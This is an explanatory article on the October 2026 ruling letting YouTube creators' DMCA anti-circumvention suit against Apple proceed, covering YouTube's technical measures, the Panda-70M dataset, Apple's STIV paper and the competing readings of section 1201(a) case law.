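# The October 2026 Apple ruling and other lawsuits by YouTube creators over AI training on their videos

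## The suit against Apple and what the judge decided

In *Ted Entertainment v. Apple*, three YouTube creators accuse Apple of bypassing YouTube's technical protections to collect videos for training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. They sued in April 2026 in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. On 9 October 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg denied Apple's request to dismiss the case, so the creators can now try to prove their claims.

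The model at issue is an AI model that generates video from text or images. Developers train such models on very large numbers of existing clips, each with a written description, and YouTube is one of the few places with that much footage. Several developers face suits over how they obtained that footage. Judges have also ruled on early motions in cases against Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat; ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok; Runway, which makes video generators; and Suno and Udio, which make music generators.

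The suit against Apple rests on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that, among other things, bans breaking certain digital locks on copyrighted works. Anyone can watch the creators' videos on YouTube for free, without an account. The two sides mainly disagree about whether such videos are nonetheless behind the kind of lock the DMCA protects.

### Three creators, one claim

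The lead plaintiff, Ted Entertainment, is Ethan and Hila Klein's California media company. It has posted more than 5,800 original videos on YouTube, with over 4 billion total views. The Kleins have been involved in disputes over when a "reaction" video may lawfully reuse someone else's footage. The other two plaintiffs make golf videos. Matt Fisher posts many instructional videos, and Golfholics is a company with a channel of the same name. The figures below are from the first version of the complaint, Ted Entertainment's *Consolidated Class Action Complaint*.

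| Plaintiff | Channels | Subscribers | Videos in Panda-70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Entertainment | h3h3 Productions; H3 Podcast Highlights | over 2.6 million | 155; 283 |
| Matt Fisher | MrShortGame Golf | over 500,000 | 8 |
| Golfholics | Golfholics | over 130,000 | 62 |

Panda-70M, in the last column, is an index dataset of about 70 million captioned clips from YouTube, which Snap researchers released in 2024. An index dataset lists video addresses, time stamps and captions but holds no video files. The plaintiffs count 508 of their own videos in it, and it is their link to Apple: they point to a peer-reviewed paper in which Apple's researchers disclosed that they had trained a text-to-video model on Panda-70M. (The creators call the model "Apple AI Video", which is their label.)

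The three plaintiffs are suing for themselves and for a nationwide class of YouTube creators whose videos, they allege, Apple took in the same way. The suit is still a proposed class action, which means a judge has not yet certified (approved) the class. HotHardware noted this in July in *Apple Defends Scraping YouTube Videos For AI Training In Copyright Case*. A ruling that the three plaintiffs' claim may proceed does not certify the class, because certification is a separate decision with its own tests.

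The complaint makes one legal claim, that Apple bypassed YouTube's access controls in breach of section 1201(a) of the DMCA. An access control is technology that makes a person meet some condition before getting to a work. The creators accept that YouTube shows their videos to the public, but they say it does so only through its own player, which receives the video in pieces over temporary links, while the underlying file stays out of reach. They say Apple sought the files themselves, and they name five measures that stood in its way, including the rolling cipher, which scrambles the address of a video file in a way that keeps changing.

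Although the case is about copying millions of videos, the creators do not claim copyright infringement, largely for a practical reason. The owner of an American work generally has to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and the creators acknowledge that most YouTube videos are not registered. A claim under section 1201(a) does not require registration, so it is open to a class of YouTubers who never registered their videos, most of whom could not sue for infringement.

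The allegation that Apple used Panda-70M is supported by the published research paper. How Apple obtained the footage is less certain. Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs plead that part "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but have no first-hand knowledge of it. They allege that Apple ran automated download programs on virtual machines (software that imitates separate computers) and rotated the machines' IP addresses, the numbers that identify a device on the internet, to keep YouTube from blocking them. If that is wrong, little is left of the case, because the DMCA claim concerns getting around YouTube's blocking, not the training.

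### The words of section 1201(a)

The ban reads, "No person shall circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" under copyright. What it covers depends on how the statute defines "circumvent a technological measure" and "effectively controls access to a work."

A measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", it requires a person to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to get to the work. For example, a password counts as information, and the unscrambling that a licensed DVD player performs on a disc counts as a process. The word "effectively" refers to what the measure does, not how strong it is. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal judge in New York rejected the argument that the scrambling on DVDs fell outside the law because it was weak.

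To "circumvent" a measure is to descramble a scrambled work, decrypt an encrypted one, or otherwise "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure "without the authority of the copyright owner". The first two examples involve undoing a code, but the verbs after "otherwise" are broader. "Avoid" and "bypass" could cover someone who gets around a measure and leaves it intact. Apple disputes, among other things, how much broader these verbs are.

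The statute does not define "access". This hardly matters for a locked film that nobody can watch without paying, because getting to the film and watching it amount to the same thing. On YouTube, members of the public have access to a video in the sense that they can watch it, but they have no access, or none that YouTube intends, to the file that the player uses to show it.

This gap matters because of Section 1201(b), which covers measures that protect against copying and other uses. These are called copy controls, or "use controls" in Apple's briefs. The section bans dealing in tools that defeat them, but not the act of defeating them. A company that bypasses YouTube's measures for its own purposes therefore breaks this law if they are access controls, but if they are only copy controls, it does not, and the creators have no claim under it.

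### From complaint to ruling

The creators sued Apple on 3 April 2026. Berg reported in *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* (2026) that YouTube creators brought proposed class actions against Amazon and OpenAI the same day, in federal courts in Seattle and California, with the same core accusation.

Apple filed a motion to dismiss on 1 July, arguing that the complaint states no valid claim even if the facts it alleges are true. Apple's lead lawyer is Dale Cendali of Kirkland & Ellis. She is also lead lawyer on the copyright owner's side of another AI case, the publisher Thomson Reuters's suit against the AI company ROSS Intelligence, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows copyright suits against AI developers, noted in *Apple, now represented by Dale Cendali, asks court to dismiss DMCA claim* (2026).

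Apple's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss or Strike* (2026) was set for a hearing on 6 August. Apple mainly argued that a video open to the public is not behind an access control. MacRumors, in *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Filed by Three YouTube Channels* (2026), quoted the brief's summary of how the public reaches the videos: "No password. No payment. No lock. No key." Apple also argued that YouTube's terms of service allowed it to access them. As a fallback, it asked the court to strike the parts of the requested relief that, according to HotHardware, were tied to copyright infringement rather than circumvention. Apple had some basis for this objection, since the creators' complaint referred to its "massive and ongoing infringement" but pleaded no infringement claim.

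The creators filed an amended complaint on 14 July instead of defending the original, adding more detail on why YouTube's measures control access. Federal procedure lets a plaintiff amend a complaint once without permission within 21 days of a motion to dismiss. ChatGPT Is Eating the World described the amendment as an attempt to "beef up" the allegations on the point Apple had attacked. Because an amended complaint replaces the original, Apple's first motion became moot.

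Two weeks later, on 28 July, Apple (2026) moved again. This time it asked only for dismissal, and for dismissal "with prejudice", which would have barred the creators from trying a third version. Its lawyers argued that the creators had already had one chance to mend the complaint and had added jargon instead. They gave three grounds and called each of them independent of the others:

- YouTube's measures limit what people can do with a video and do not control access to it.
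- Members of the public watching in the ordinary way never have to deal with the measures, so the measures do not "require" anything of them.
- Apple, even on the creators' account, disregarded the measures or complied with them, and neither is circumvention.

The brief's wording had also changed slightly, from "No payment" in the July 1 version to "No encryption" in the new one. The new wording was more contentious because the creators had alleged from the start that YouTube encrypts the address of each video file. Apple's lawyers were relying on the difference between encrypting a video's address and encrypting the video itself.

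Ted Entertainment filed its *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Apple’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026) on 24 August, with arguments on section 1201(a) and the legal standard. The court had set the hearing for 1 October. Seeborg, the district's chief judge, issued his ruling on Friday, 9 October.

### What a motion to dismiss tests

Apple filed its motion to dismiss under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A judge deciding such a motion takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether those facts would amount to a breach of the law. The judge hears no testimony at this stage, and Apple cannot present evidence that it never ran the download programs.

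Since two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the alleged facts must still make the claim plausible, not merely conceivable, and a judge disregards bare legal conclusions. A complaint that consisted only of the sentence "Apple circumvented YouTube's access controls" would fail. This is why Apple's lawyers wrote that the creators refer to circumvention only "conclusorily", and why the creators described YouTube's systems more fully in their amended complaint.

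The test is more lenient toward the creators on facts than on law. If Apple were right that section 1201(a) can never cover a video the public may watch, the claim would fail however much detail the creators gave about ciphers and tokens, and the judge could end the case without hearing any evidence. Apple wanted such a ruling, which would also have helped every other developer facing a similar suit.

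Denying a motion to dismiss means that the complaint describes something that could be unlawful, not that it happened. A judge can leave much open at this stage, as in the Udio case. Record companies accused the music generator's maker of circumventing YouTube's measures to assemble a training collection, and a New York judge denied the motion to dismiss, the law firm Loeb & Loeb recounts in *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026). But the judge held only that the companies had successfully alleged some technical measures, and left the exact nature of those measures to be determined on a fuller record, Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2026).

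### The ruling of 9 October

Seeborg let the creators' claim against Apple go ahead. This account of his reasoning relies on press reports rather than the order itself. MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) broke the news on the Monday after the ruling, and the Russian trade site Sostav.ru summarised it the same day in *Apple предстоит суд с авторами видео на YouTube* (2026). According to Sostav.ru, the judge disagreed with Apple's argument based on the videos' public availability. He reasoned that YouTube restricts access to videos through its own playback system, and that obtaining them by other means may violate the platform's technical restrictions and terms of use.

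That is a second-hand account in translation, so it is not very reliable on fine points, but the central idea is clear enough. A video can be open to viewers and still be subject to an access control if YouTube provides access only through its player. The word "may" fits the stage of the case, since the judge had to decide whether the creators' version was legally possible and factually plausible.

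The reference to terms of use is harder to explain, because breaking a website's terms is usually a contract issue, while section 1201(a) concerns technical measures. The terms may be relevant to whether access was authorised. Circumvention has to be "without the authority of the copyright owner", and terms that allow viewing only through the player would be evidence that nobody authorised another means of access. Apple had cited the same terms to argue the opposite. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the judge used the terms in this way.

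They also don't cover Apple's second and third grounds. Any one of the three grounds would have been enough to defeat the only claim in the case, and the claim survived, so none of them can have succeeded at this stage. Seeborg may have rejected the other two as readings of the statute, or left them for later because they depend on disputed facts. Apple could raise them again with evidence if he left them for later, but would face a much harder task if he rejected them.

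Sostav.ru adds that the court has yet to weigh the evidence or decide whether Apple broke the law. A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss normally next files an answer, which admits or denies each allegation and is due within 14 days unless the judge sets another date. An immediate appeal is possible but uncommon. The denial of a motion to dismiss is not a final judgment, so Apple would normally need permission from both Seeborg and the appeals court above him, the Ninth Circuit.

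Discovery, when each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, is more valuable to the creators. Apple's engineers know how they obtained the videos listed in Panda-70M, what software they used and whether YouTube ever blocked it. The creators had to plead most of this on information and belief.

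## How a YouTube video becomes training data

Apple has not yet had to disclose how it collected its footage, but the court filings describe how YouTube delivers a video and what makes it hard to copy. The researchers who built the datasets have also published how they turned videos into training clips. The example here is a ten-minute putting lesson like those Matt Fisher posts on MrShortGame Golf.

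### What happens when someone presses play

When Fisher uploads the lesson, YouTube stores the video file on its servers and automatically applies its technical measures. The lesson then has two addresses. The page address, which people copy from the browser's address bar and share, leads to a web page with YouTube's player. The file address leads to the video file. Viewers never see the file address because the player handles it in the background.

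The player is a program that YouTube sends to the viewer's browser along with the page. It requests the lesson one short segment at a time, and YouTube's server checks each request before sending the segment. According to Ted Entertainment, the player discards each segment after playing it, so the viewer's device never holds the complete lesson as a file that anyone could open or copy. Ted Entertainment says that even subscribers to YouTube's paid Premium plan who "download" a video can play it offline only inside the YouTube app, and only for a limited time.

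Apple's lawyers consider the segments irrelevant. They compare the viewer to someone reading a book one page at a time or hearing a four-minute song on the radio, who has access to the whole work, just not all at once. The comparison is fair for watching but fits training less well, because a developer has to cut, sort and caption the footage and then run it through the model several times. Those steps require a stored file, which ordinary playback doesn't leave behind.

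### The five measures

The creators name five technical measures that protect the file, and they argue that circumventing any one of them breaks the law. The next section discusses whether these measures are access controls in the legal sense. The creators also used this list in amended complaints against Meta and ByteDance, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Ted Entertainment files 1st Amended Complaint v. Meta* (2026).

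Three of the measures, the rolling cipher, the session links and the proof-of-origin tokens, operate whenever anyone plays a video, and viewers don't notice them. The other two, IP blocks and CAPTCHA tests, appear only when YouTube detects traffic that looks automated or excessive. Apple's lawyers divide the five in the same way, calling the first three "Playback Connectors" and the other two "Automation Detectors". The labels are part of the argument, since "connector" suggests something that helps viewers reach a video rather than something that keeps people out.

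#### Rolling cipher

When someone opens the page for Fisher's lesson, YouTube sends the player playback data that includes a scrambled "signature", a string of characters needed to make a working file address. The player contains the instructions for unscrambling it, and the server delivers the video only if the signature is unscrambled. In effect, the server is checking that the request has been through the player's own code. YouTube changes the scrambling method from time to time, which is why people call the cipher "rolling".

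Apple distinguishes between the address and the video. The creators don't dispute that anyone with a working address receives an ordinary, unencrypted video. They answer that the address is the only way to reach the file on YouTube's servers, and that a lock on a door controls access to a room even if nothing inside is locked up.

Apple also describes the underlying file address as "static" and says that someone who already has it can fetch the video directly, without going through the cipher. This is harder to reconcile with the creators' account, which says the links that deliver video soon stop working.

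#### Short-lived session links

Once the player has produced a valid address, YouTube issues only a temporary link. The link carries an expiry time and details identifying the viewer's software, and YouTube signs it cryptographically so the server can detect tampering. With each request, the server checks that the link has not expired and belongs to the playback session for which YouTube issued it. If someone copied the link to Fisher's lesson and tried it after it expired, the server would refuse the request.

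Apple points out that a user can renew an expired link and that the new link works as intended. The creators agree that links can be renewed, but they object to software that renews them automatically, at machine speed and outside normal viewing, because this makes the time limit ineffective.

#### Proof-of-origin tokens

During playback, YouTube's player generates tokens, which are small pieces of data that serve as credentials, and attaches them to its requests for video segments. The server validates the tokens before it sends any video. They are meant to show that the requests come from YouTube's player.

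The creators wrote in their original complaint that YouTube's servers deny or "degrade" requests with missing, forged or reused tokens. The word "degrade" weakens their claim, since a degraded request may still deliver something. In their August brief, Ted Entertainment and the others made the stronger claim that nobody can stream a video at all without the tokens. Apple says the servers accept a valid token whether it comes from the player or from a program outside it, and that a program can reuse valid tokens.

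#### IP blocking and rate limits

YouTube monitors how many requests come from each IP address and how often. If the number passes a threshold, YouTube can slow the requests, refuse some of them or block the address. A computer trying to collect a million videos is much more likely to reach the threshold than someone watching putting lessons all evening.

This measure therefore depends on the requester's behaviour, not on the particular video. The creators present it as a second layer of protection, because someone who has found a way to get one file still can't easily get a large number of them. Apple sees it as closer to a rule about using the site, because YouTube is blocking someone it had already given access. Apple also notes that the creators allege a blocked user can continue from another IP address.

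#### CAPTCHA tests

A CAPTCHA is a test that should be easy for a person and hard for a program, such as picking out the photographs with a bus. YouTube may show one when traffic looks automated or suspicious, and it withholds further video data until someone completes the test. Most viewers rarely or never see one.

In the amended complaint, the creators wrote that YouTube "typically" requires a CAPTCHA when it detects suspicious traffic. Apple reads this as an admission that YouTube sometimes doesn't require one. It adds that, by the creators' own account, a user who switches IP addresses can keep watching without ever completing a CAPTCHA.

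### From videos to lists of clips

Before Fisher's lesson can be used to train a text-to-video model, it has to be split into short clips, each with a sentence describing what it shows. Snap did this for millions of videos to make Panda-70M, the index dataset that connects the creators to Apple. Snap started from an older index dataset called HD-VILA-100M.

*Advancing High-Resolution Video-Language Representation with Large-Scale Video Transcriptions* (Xue, Hang and colleagues, 2021) describes HD-VILA-100M, a dataset built at Microsoft Research Asia to train models to relate language to video, for tasks such as finding a video from a written query. The researchers listed 14 million videos from popular YouTube channels, such as BBC Earth, and from two existing datasets. They kept videos that had subtitles and a resolution of 720p, limited each category to 30,000 hours, and downloaded only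 those with English transcripts. This left 3.3 million videos, about 42 years of footage.

Xue and colleagues cut this footage according to what people were saying. YouTube's subtitles are often machine-made fragments without punctuation, so the researchers first used software to restore the sentences, then matched each sentence to a stretch of video using the subtitles' time stamps. Under this method, a clip from Fisher's lesson would last about 13 seconds and be paired with what he said in it.

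That is often a poor description of the picture. Fisher might be talking about a tournament he played last year while the camera shows a ball rolling towards a hole, and a model trained on the pair would learn very little about putting. *Panda-70M* (2024) made the same criticism of datasets that rely on subtitles. Chen, Chao and colleagues, working mainly at Snap, recut and recaptioned long videos from HD-VILA-100M.

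They split each video wherever the shot changed, then rejoined neighbouring pieces that looked alike, because shot detection alone cuts a video too finely. In a trial on 1,000 long videos, shot detection gave clips averaging 4.1 seconds, while the combined method gave clips averaging 7.9 seconds with nearly as little visual change inside each one. Cutting by subtitles gave longer clips, averaging 11.8 seconds, but the picture changed much more within them.

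Paying people to caption 70 million clips would have been too expensive, so Chen and colleagues tested 31 AI captioning models and kept eight. Some took a single frame as input and others took the moving clip, and several could also use the video's title, description or subtitles. Each of the eight generated a caption for every clip. Human annotators then chose the best caption for each of 100,000 videos, and the researchers used those choices to train another model, which selected the captions for the whole dataset.

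Which caption is best is partly a matter of taste. When other people repeated the annotators' task, they agreed with the original choice only 44.9% of the time, and the trained model matched it 35.9% of the time. But the eight models did much better together than individually. In a human evaluation of sample videos, which used a larger pool of models, no single model wrote a good caption for more than 31% of the videos, but at least one model did for 84.7% of them.

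| | HD-VILA-100M | Panda-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Source videos, according to its paper | 3.3 million | 3.8 million |
| Clips | 103 million | 70.8 million |
| Total length | 371,500 hours | 166,800 hours |
| Average clip | 13.4 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Text with each clip | Speech from subtitles, 32.5 words on average | AI-written caption, 13.2 words on average |

The counts of Panda-70M's source videos conflict. Chen and colleagues say they took all 3.8 million from HD-VILA-100M, but the HD-VILA-100M paper reports only 3.3 million. Ted Entertainment puts the Panda-70M count at 3,098,462. The legal argument is the same whichever count is right, but the parties will need a reliable one if they ever have to work out how many videos and creators the case covers.

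Chen and colleagues also tested whether training on their clips improved a video generator. They trained AnimateDiff, an existing generator, on 2.5 million clips from Panda-70M and compared it with the released version, which its developers had trained on a different set of 2.5 million. The Panda-70M version scored 421.9 and the released version 499.3 on a standard measure of how far generated videos differ from real ones, where lower is better. This improvement gave developers with no captioned footage of their own good reason to want the dataset.

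### Why the list is not enough

For Fisher's lesson, Panda-70M would hold the video's address, the start and end of each clip, and the captions, while the footage stays on YouTube. *Panda-70M* (2024), a project page by Chen, Siarohin and colleagues, lists the full training list as a 2.73-gigabyte download and the videos it refers to as about 36 terabytes, roughly 13,000 times as much. Training a video generator requires that footage as well as the captions, one of which reads, "A woman is playing golf at an outdoor driving range."

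The page therefore includes code for downloading the videos as well as the list. Its licence limits the dataset and code to non-commercial research, and Snap offers to remove videos on request. The creators object that Snap had no rights in their videos to grant or withhold. Snap can take Fisher's lesson off its list, but that doesn't delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

Researchers who publish a list instead of the footage avoid distributing enormous quantities of other people's videos. Each developer who wants the footage then has to get it, usually from YouTube, so the same video may be downloaded many times.

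The practice has continued on a larger scale. LAION, known for its open training datasets, downloaded 80 million videos totalling 10 million hours for a collection described in its *Open Research Dataset*. That is about 60 times the length of Panda-70M. According to LAION, the release consists of addresses and captions, as Panda-70M's did, along with other data about the videos and the code used for training.

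### The Apple research paper

The creators rely on a 2024 paper, *STIV*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues at Apple and the University of California, Los Angeles. *STIV* describes a method for building one model that can make a video from text alone or from text and a starting image. The largest version has 8.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. On a common benchmark for text-to-video models, it scored higher than several commercial rivals of the time, including Gen-3 from Runway, another defendant in these suits.

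The creators quote the words "our data sources include Panda-70M" from the section on data. The rest of that sentence lists a second source, "an internally curated high-quality dataset of 42M videos", without giving its origin. Lin and colleagues assembled more than 90 million pairs of videos and captions from the two sources.

They filtered Panda-70M before training on it, using software to find abrupt scene changes and scoring clips for motion, visual appeal, sharpness and the amount of on-screen text. This produced a smaller set they called Panda-30M, and a stricter selection from it called Panda-10M. In a test with one of their smaller models, Panda-10M gave slightly better results than Panda-30M, despite having far fewer clips. They also wrote new captions with a different AI model, because they found that existing captions were often wrong or vague about movement. Near the end of the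 process, they trained the model further on 20,000 videos chosen from Panda-70M.

This is good evidence that Apple's researchers had the footage, because software can't measure the motion in a clip or write a new caption for it from just a URL and a time stamp. The creators' case would be weaker if the paper had only mentioned that Panda-70M existed.

If the names reflect the sizes, Panda-30M dropped more than half of the clips in Panda-70M, so finding 508 of the plaintiffs' videos in the original list does not prove that Apple trained on any particular one. But this probably helps Apple less than it might seem, because the creators are suing over how Apple got the videos, and someone had to fetch a clip before the software could reject it. The claim would be the same if Apple circumvented YouTube's measures to get Fisher's lesson and then discarded it.

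In the passage that the creators cite, Lin and colleagues start with videos that had already been collected, and don't say who collected them, when, or from where. Several of the suits raise the issue of whether a company's use of a dataset is enough to show that the company downloaded the videos, and a later section compares those suits. Lin and colleagues also present STIV as research, with a method that others can follow. The creators allege that Apple plans to sell the technology, but a claim under section 1201(a) does not depend on any such plan.

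### How Apple allegedly fetched the videos

To fill in the missing step, the creators allege that Apple used yt-dlp, a free and open-source download program, or something very similar. According to Ted Entertainment, such a program reproduces the unscrambling that YouTube's player normally does. It can then make requests that the server accepts without the player, and save the result as a complete video file. The complaint compares the program to "a bootleg key".

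A program like this deals with the rolling cipher but doesn't stop YouTube from noticing millions of requests. The creators allege that Apple therefore used many virtual machines with changing IP addresses, and that when YouTube blocked one address, the downloads continued from another. Spreading the work across many machines would also have kept CAPTCHA tests from interrupting it. The creators also say Apple's software kept obtaining fresh session links and copied or reused the tokens that YouTube expects from its player.

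The creators infer all this from the scale of the task. They argue that nobody could collect that many videos from YouTube without defeating its protections, and that a single machine at a fixed IP address would have been blocked almost at once. The inference is reasonable for the IP blocks, which exist to stop bulk downloading. It is weaker for CAPTCHA tests, because Apple may never have faced one if the changing IP addresses worked as alleged.

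The creators also allow for the possibility that someone else downloaded the videos for Apple. Their complaint covers downloading "directly and through agents, contractors, and affiliates", and they want to ask in discovery about any data Apple bought from third parties. Separately, they allege that Apple scraped YouTube to build its own datasets. They give no details, but the 42 million videos in Apple's internal dataset are an obvious place to check for scraped material.

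A developer could download Fisher's lesson once and cut all the clips from the saved copy, or it could go back to YouTube for the source video each time it extracts a clip. The creators say that extracting each clip means going back, and that every clip therefore involves a separate act of circumvention. Panda-70M has about 19 clips for each source video, based on the figures in its paper.

Apple's lawyers find two different accounts in the same complaint. In the first, Apple complied with YouTube's measures, using IP addresses, renewed links and tokens that YouTube accepted as valid. In the second, Apple went directly to the addresses listed in Panda-70M and collected videos that were not encrypted, so there was no cipher to undo. The difficulty with the second account is that Panda-70M lists the addresses of YouTube's pages, which anyone can copy from a browser, and not the hidden addresses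 of the video files. Someone who followed the list to Fisher's lesson would reach the page with the player, but would still need a working file address from YouTube to download the video.

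## Does YouTube control access or only copying?

Section 1201(a) covers Apple's alleged downloads only if at least one of YouTube's five measures is an access control. Apple's lawyers say all five are copy controls. Snap, Suno and Udio have made the same argument. Since 2021, at least eleven rulings on YouTube's measures have gone against the side accused of bypassing them. But in some of those rulings, the judges did not decide whether the measures control access or copying, and said they would need evidence of how YouTube works.

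### What the two labels mean

An access control sets a condition that people must meet to reach a work. A copy control protects one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy the work or perform it in public. Watching a video at home is not one of those rights. A paywall is therefore an access control, because people must get past it to watch, while a lock that stops subscribers from saving the film they are watching is a copy control.

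The DMCA treats them differently:

| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the measure | Banned by section 1201(a) | Not banned |
| Dealing in tools made for bypassing it | Banned by section 1201(a) | Banned by section 1201(b) |

Nobody in the case accuses Apple of supplying download programs to other people, so only the first row applies to it.

Congress left this gap for copy controls to balance authors' rights against the public interest, according to a 1998 Copyright Office summary that Apple cites. If someone bypasses a copy control to make an unlawful copy, the owner can sue for copyright infringement. If the copy is lawful, perhaps because it is fair use (copying that the law permits without the owner's consent), a ban on bypassing the control would take away a freedom the public already had. Before the DMCA, copyright law gave owners no comparable claim against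 people who merely accessed a work without permission.

The gap is a bigger problem for the creators than for the record companies suing Suno and Udio. The companies also claim infringement, so they would still have a case if YouTube's measures turned out to control only copying. Most of the YouTubers in the proposed class never registered their videos, so they have no infringement claim.

A single measure can control both access and copying. Ted Entertainment points out that the Copyright Office calls such measures "merged access and copy controls". The Ninth Circuit has also accepted the idea. Apple therefore gains little by showing that YouTube's measures prevent downloading, because its argument works only if those measures don't also control access.

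### Apple's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can watch the creators' videos on YouTube.
2. A person who can watch a video has access to the work.
3. YouTube's measures therefore leave access alone and limit only what people do afterwards, such as downloading or scraping.
4. Measures of that sort are copy controls, so bypassing them does not breach section 1201(a).

The creators agree that anyone can watch the videos, but they argue that watching is not the only kind of access and that YouTube's measures affect watching too.

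Apple's claim that watching is access depends on the difference between a work and a copy. In copyright law, a work is what someone created, and a copy is an object or file that holds it. Matt Fisher's putting lesson is the same work in YouTube's player as in a file on a developer's server. Section 1201(a) protects access to a "work", so Apple argues that a viewer who has seen the lesson already has the access the law covers. The creators had helped this argument by writing in their complaint that the files are not distinct from the works. Ted Entertainment answers that this statement was meant to show that the files Apple took are copyrighted works. It also argues that one work can exist in several copies with different conditions of access.

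Apple's lawyers illustrate the distinction with a painting. If the owner locks it in a black box, nobody can see or use it without opening the box. If a museum shows it in a glass box, visitors can look at it but can't run it through a photocopier. They say section 1201(a) covers black boxes, section 1201(b) covers glass ones, and YouTube is a glass box.

The glass box comparison implies that access controls must be more absolute than the statute requires. A museum's ticket gate controls access to the paintings even though most people who walk up to it get in. The creators similarly point out that Congress wrote "controls access" when it could have written "prevents access". The comparison also assumes that visitors see the painting without passing any check. According to the creators, nobody sees a YouTube video until the player has solved the rolling cipher and supplied a valid token.

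Apple has better support in the records of Congress. Marybeth Peters, who ran the Copyright Office when Congress was considering the DMCA, testified that section 1201(b) might cover technology that "blocks users from downloading copies". A House committee wrote that the ban on circumvention does not apply to what people do once they have "obtained authorized access to a copy of a work". That phrase helps Apple less than it seems to, because someone who streams a video from YouTube, unlike someone who buys a DVD, arguably never gets a copy.

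### MDY v. Blizzard and Lexmark

The two appeals court decisions that Apple relies on most are about a video game and a printer.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), MDY sold a bot that automatically played Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. To keep bots out, Blizzard used a program called Warden, which scanned a player's computer before letting it connect to the game's servers and kept checking during play. The Ninth Circuit held that Warden did not control access to the game's code or its individual images and sounds, because players had these on their own computers and could reach them without going through Warden. It held that Warden did control access to the live game world, which existed only while a player was connected to the servers.

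Apple cites the Ninth Circuit's statement in the decision that judges must read sections 1201(a) and 1201(b) so that neither is superfluous. It also cites a Senate report the court quoted, under which section 1201(b) covers any measure that prevents copying but does nothing to prevent access to "the plain text of the work". Apple argues that section 1201(b) would have no separate purpose if every barrier to downloading were an access control.

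This is a serious objection, but the creators can win without leaving section 1201(b) with nothing to cover. The Copyright Office's own example of a copy control is technology that prevents people from copying an e-book they have already downloaded. Those readers have the file, whereas the creators say a YouTube viewer never does. A judge could therefore call YouTube's measures access controls and still apply section 1201(b) to the e-book technology.

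Other parts of *MDY* help the creators. The Ninth Circuit held that the owner of a work behind an access control can sue over circumvention without proving infringement, and said in a footnote that the control need not be strong as long as it provides "some degree of control". YouTube videos also look more like the live game world than like the code on a player's computer, because a company's server delivers both the videos and the game world only after a check. Apple's lawyers reject this comparison. They say the Ninth Circuit was considering separate elements of a game, whereas a video and its file are one work.

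Apple's argument about open doors comes from *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers exchanged an authentication sequence with their toner cartridges, so that only Lexmark's cartridges would work. Static Control sold chips that imitated the sequence. Lexmark claimed that the sequence controlled access to the software inside the printer, but the Sixth Circuit disagreed because anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory. The judges wrote that a lock on the back door of a house does not control access to the house if the front door has no lock.

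Apple says the file addresses are static and provide this kind of unprotected access. The creators dispute this, and their amended complaint alleges that no file is ever available at a static, unsigned public address.

A different passage in *Lexmark* may help Apple more. To explain section 1201(b), the Sixth Circuit gave the example of streaming media that lets people watch a work but "prevents them from downloading a permanent copy". That description closely fits YouTube. But the case was about printers, and the judges had no evidence about how any streaming service worked. They also did not discuss a service whose player has to pass checks before it can show anything. The Sixth Circuit's decisions also don't bind courts in California.

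### The creators' answer from VidAngel

The creators rely most on *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), which binds courts in California. VidAngel streamed Hollywood films and filtered out scenes and language that its customers found objectionable. To get the films, it bought DVDs and Blu-ray discs and used software to decrypt and copy them. When the studios sued, VidAngel argued that people who buy a disc are allowed to watch it, so the encryption was only there to prevent copying.

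The Ninth Circuit rejected this. Buyers had permission to watch a disc only on a player that the studios' side had licensed to decrypt it, and that did not entitle VidAngel to decrypt the disc another way. The judges were reviewing a preliminary injunction, which stops the disputed conduct while a case continues, so they decided only that the studios were likely to win. Seeborg must nonetheless follow their reading of section 1201(a).

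Ted Entertainment draws two arguments from this. The first is that even if access means watching, as Apple says, the measures control it, because the player has to pass YouTube's checks before Fisher's lesson appears on the screen. The second is that Apple's definition is too narrow. "Access" in ordinary English includes being able to obtain something, and the measures stop people from obtaining the file. On that view, the creators would have a claim even if YouTube put no conditions on watching.

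The argument about viewing is legally safer because it doesn't imply that every download block is an access control, and it works even if Apple is right about what access means. But the creators will have to prove that the player can't show a video without passing the checks. The argument about files needs less technical proof but is more vulnerable to Apple's objection that it would leave section 1201(b) with little to cover.

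The creators also say Apple would have been just as liable if it had bypassed the cipher only to stream their videos outside YouTube's player, without saving anything. They would have lost the same advertising revenue. If the measures block unauthorised streaming as well as downloading, it is hard to call them only copy controls.

Their policy argument is less convincing. They say that if section 1201(a) did not protect works people can already stream, owners would never put their work on streaming platforms. But Ted Entertainment uploaded thousands of videos to YouTube even though no appeals court had settled the question.

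### How far a DVD resembles a free stream

*VidAngel* is a strong precedent for the creators if YouTube is like a DVD in the legally relevant ways. The right-hand column below is based on the creators' allegations, which Apple has not yet had to answer with evidence.

| | DVD | YouTube video |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled part | The film itself | The address of the file |
| What the viewer has | A complete encrypted copy | A few segments at a time |
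| What can unscramble it | A player from a licensed manufacturer | The player YouTube sends to each viewer's browser |
| Cost of watching | The price of a disc and a player | Free, usually with advertisements |

Apple's main argument is that a DVD scrambles the film itself, while YouTube doesn't scramble the video. Someone who has a disc but no key can't see the film, whereas someone who has a working file address receives an ordinary video. Apple adds that a measure can be both an access control and a copy control only if it first blocks access, for example by encrypting the work, and also limits what people can do with it. In its view, the DVD's encryption does both, while YouTube's measures only limit what people can do with the videos.

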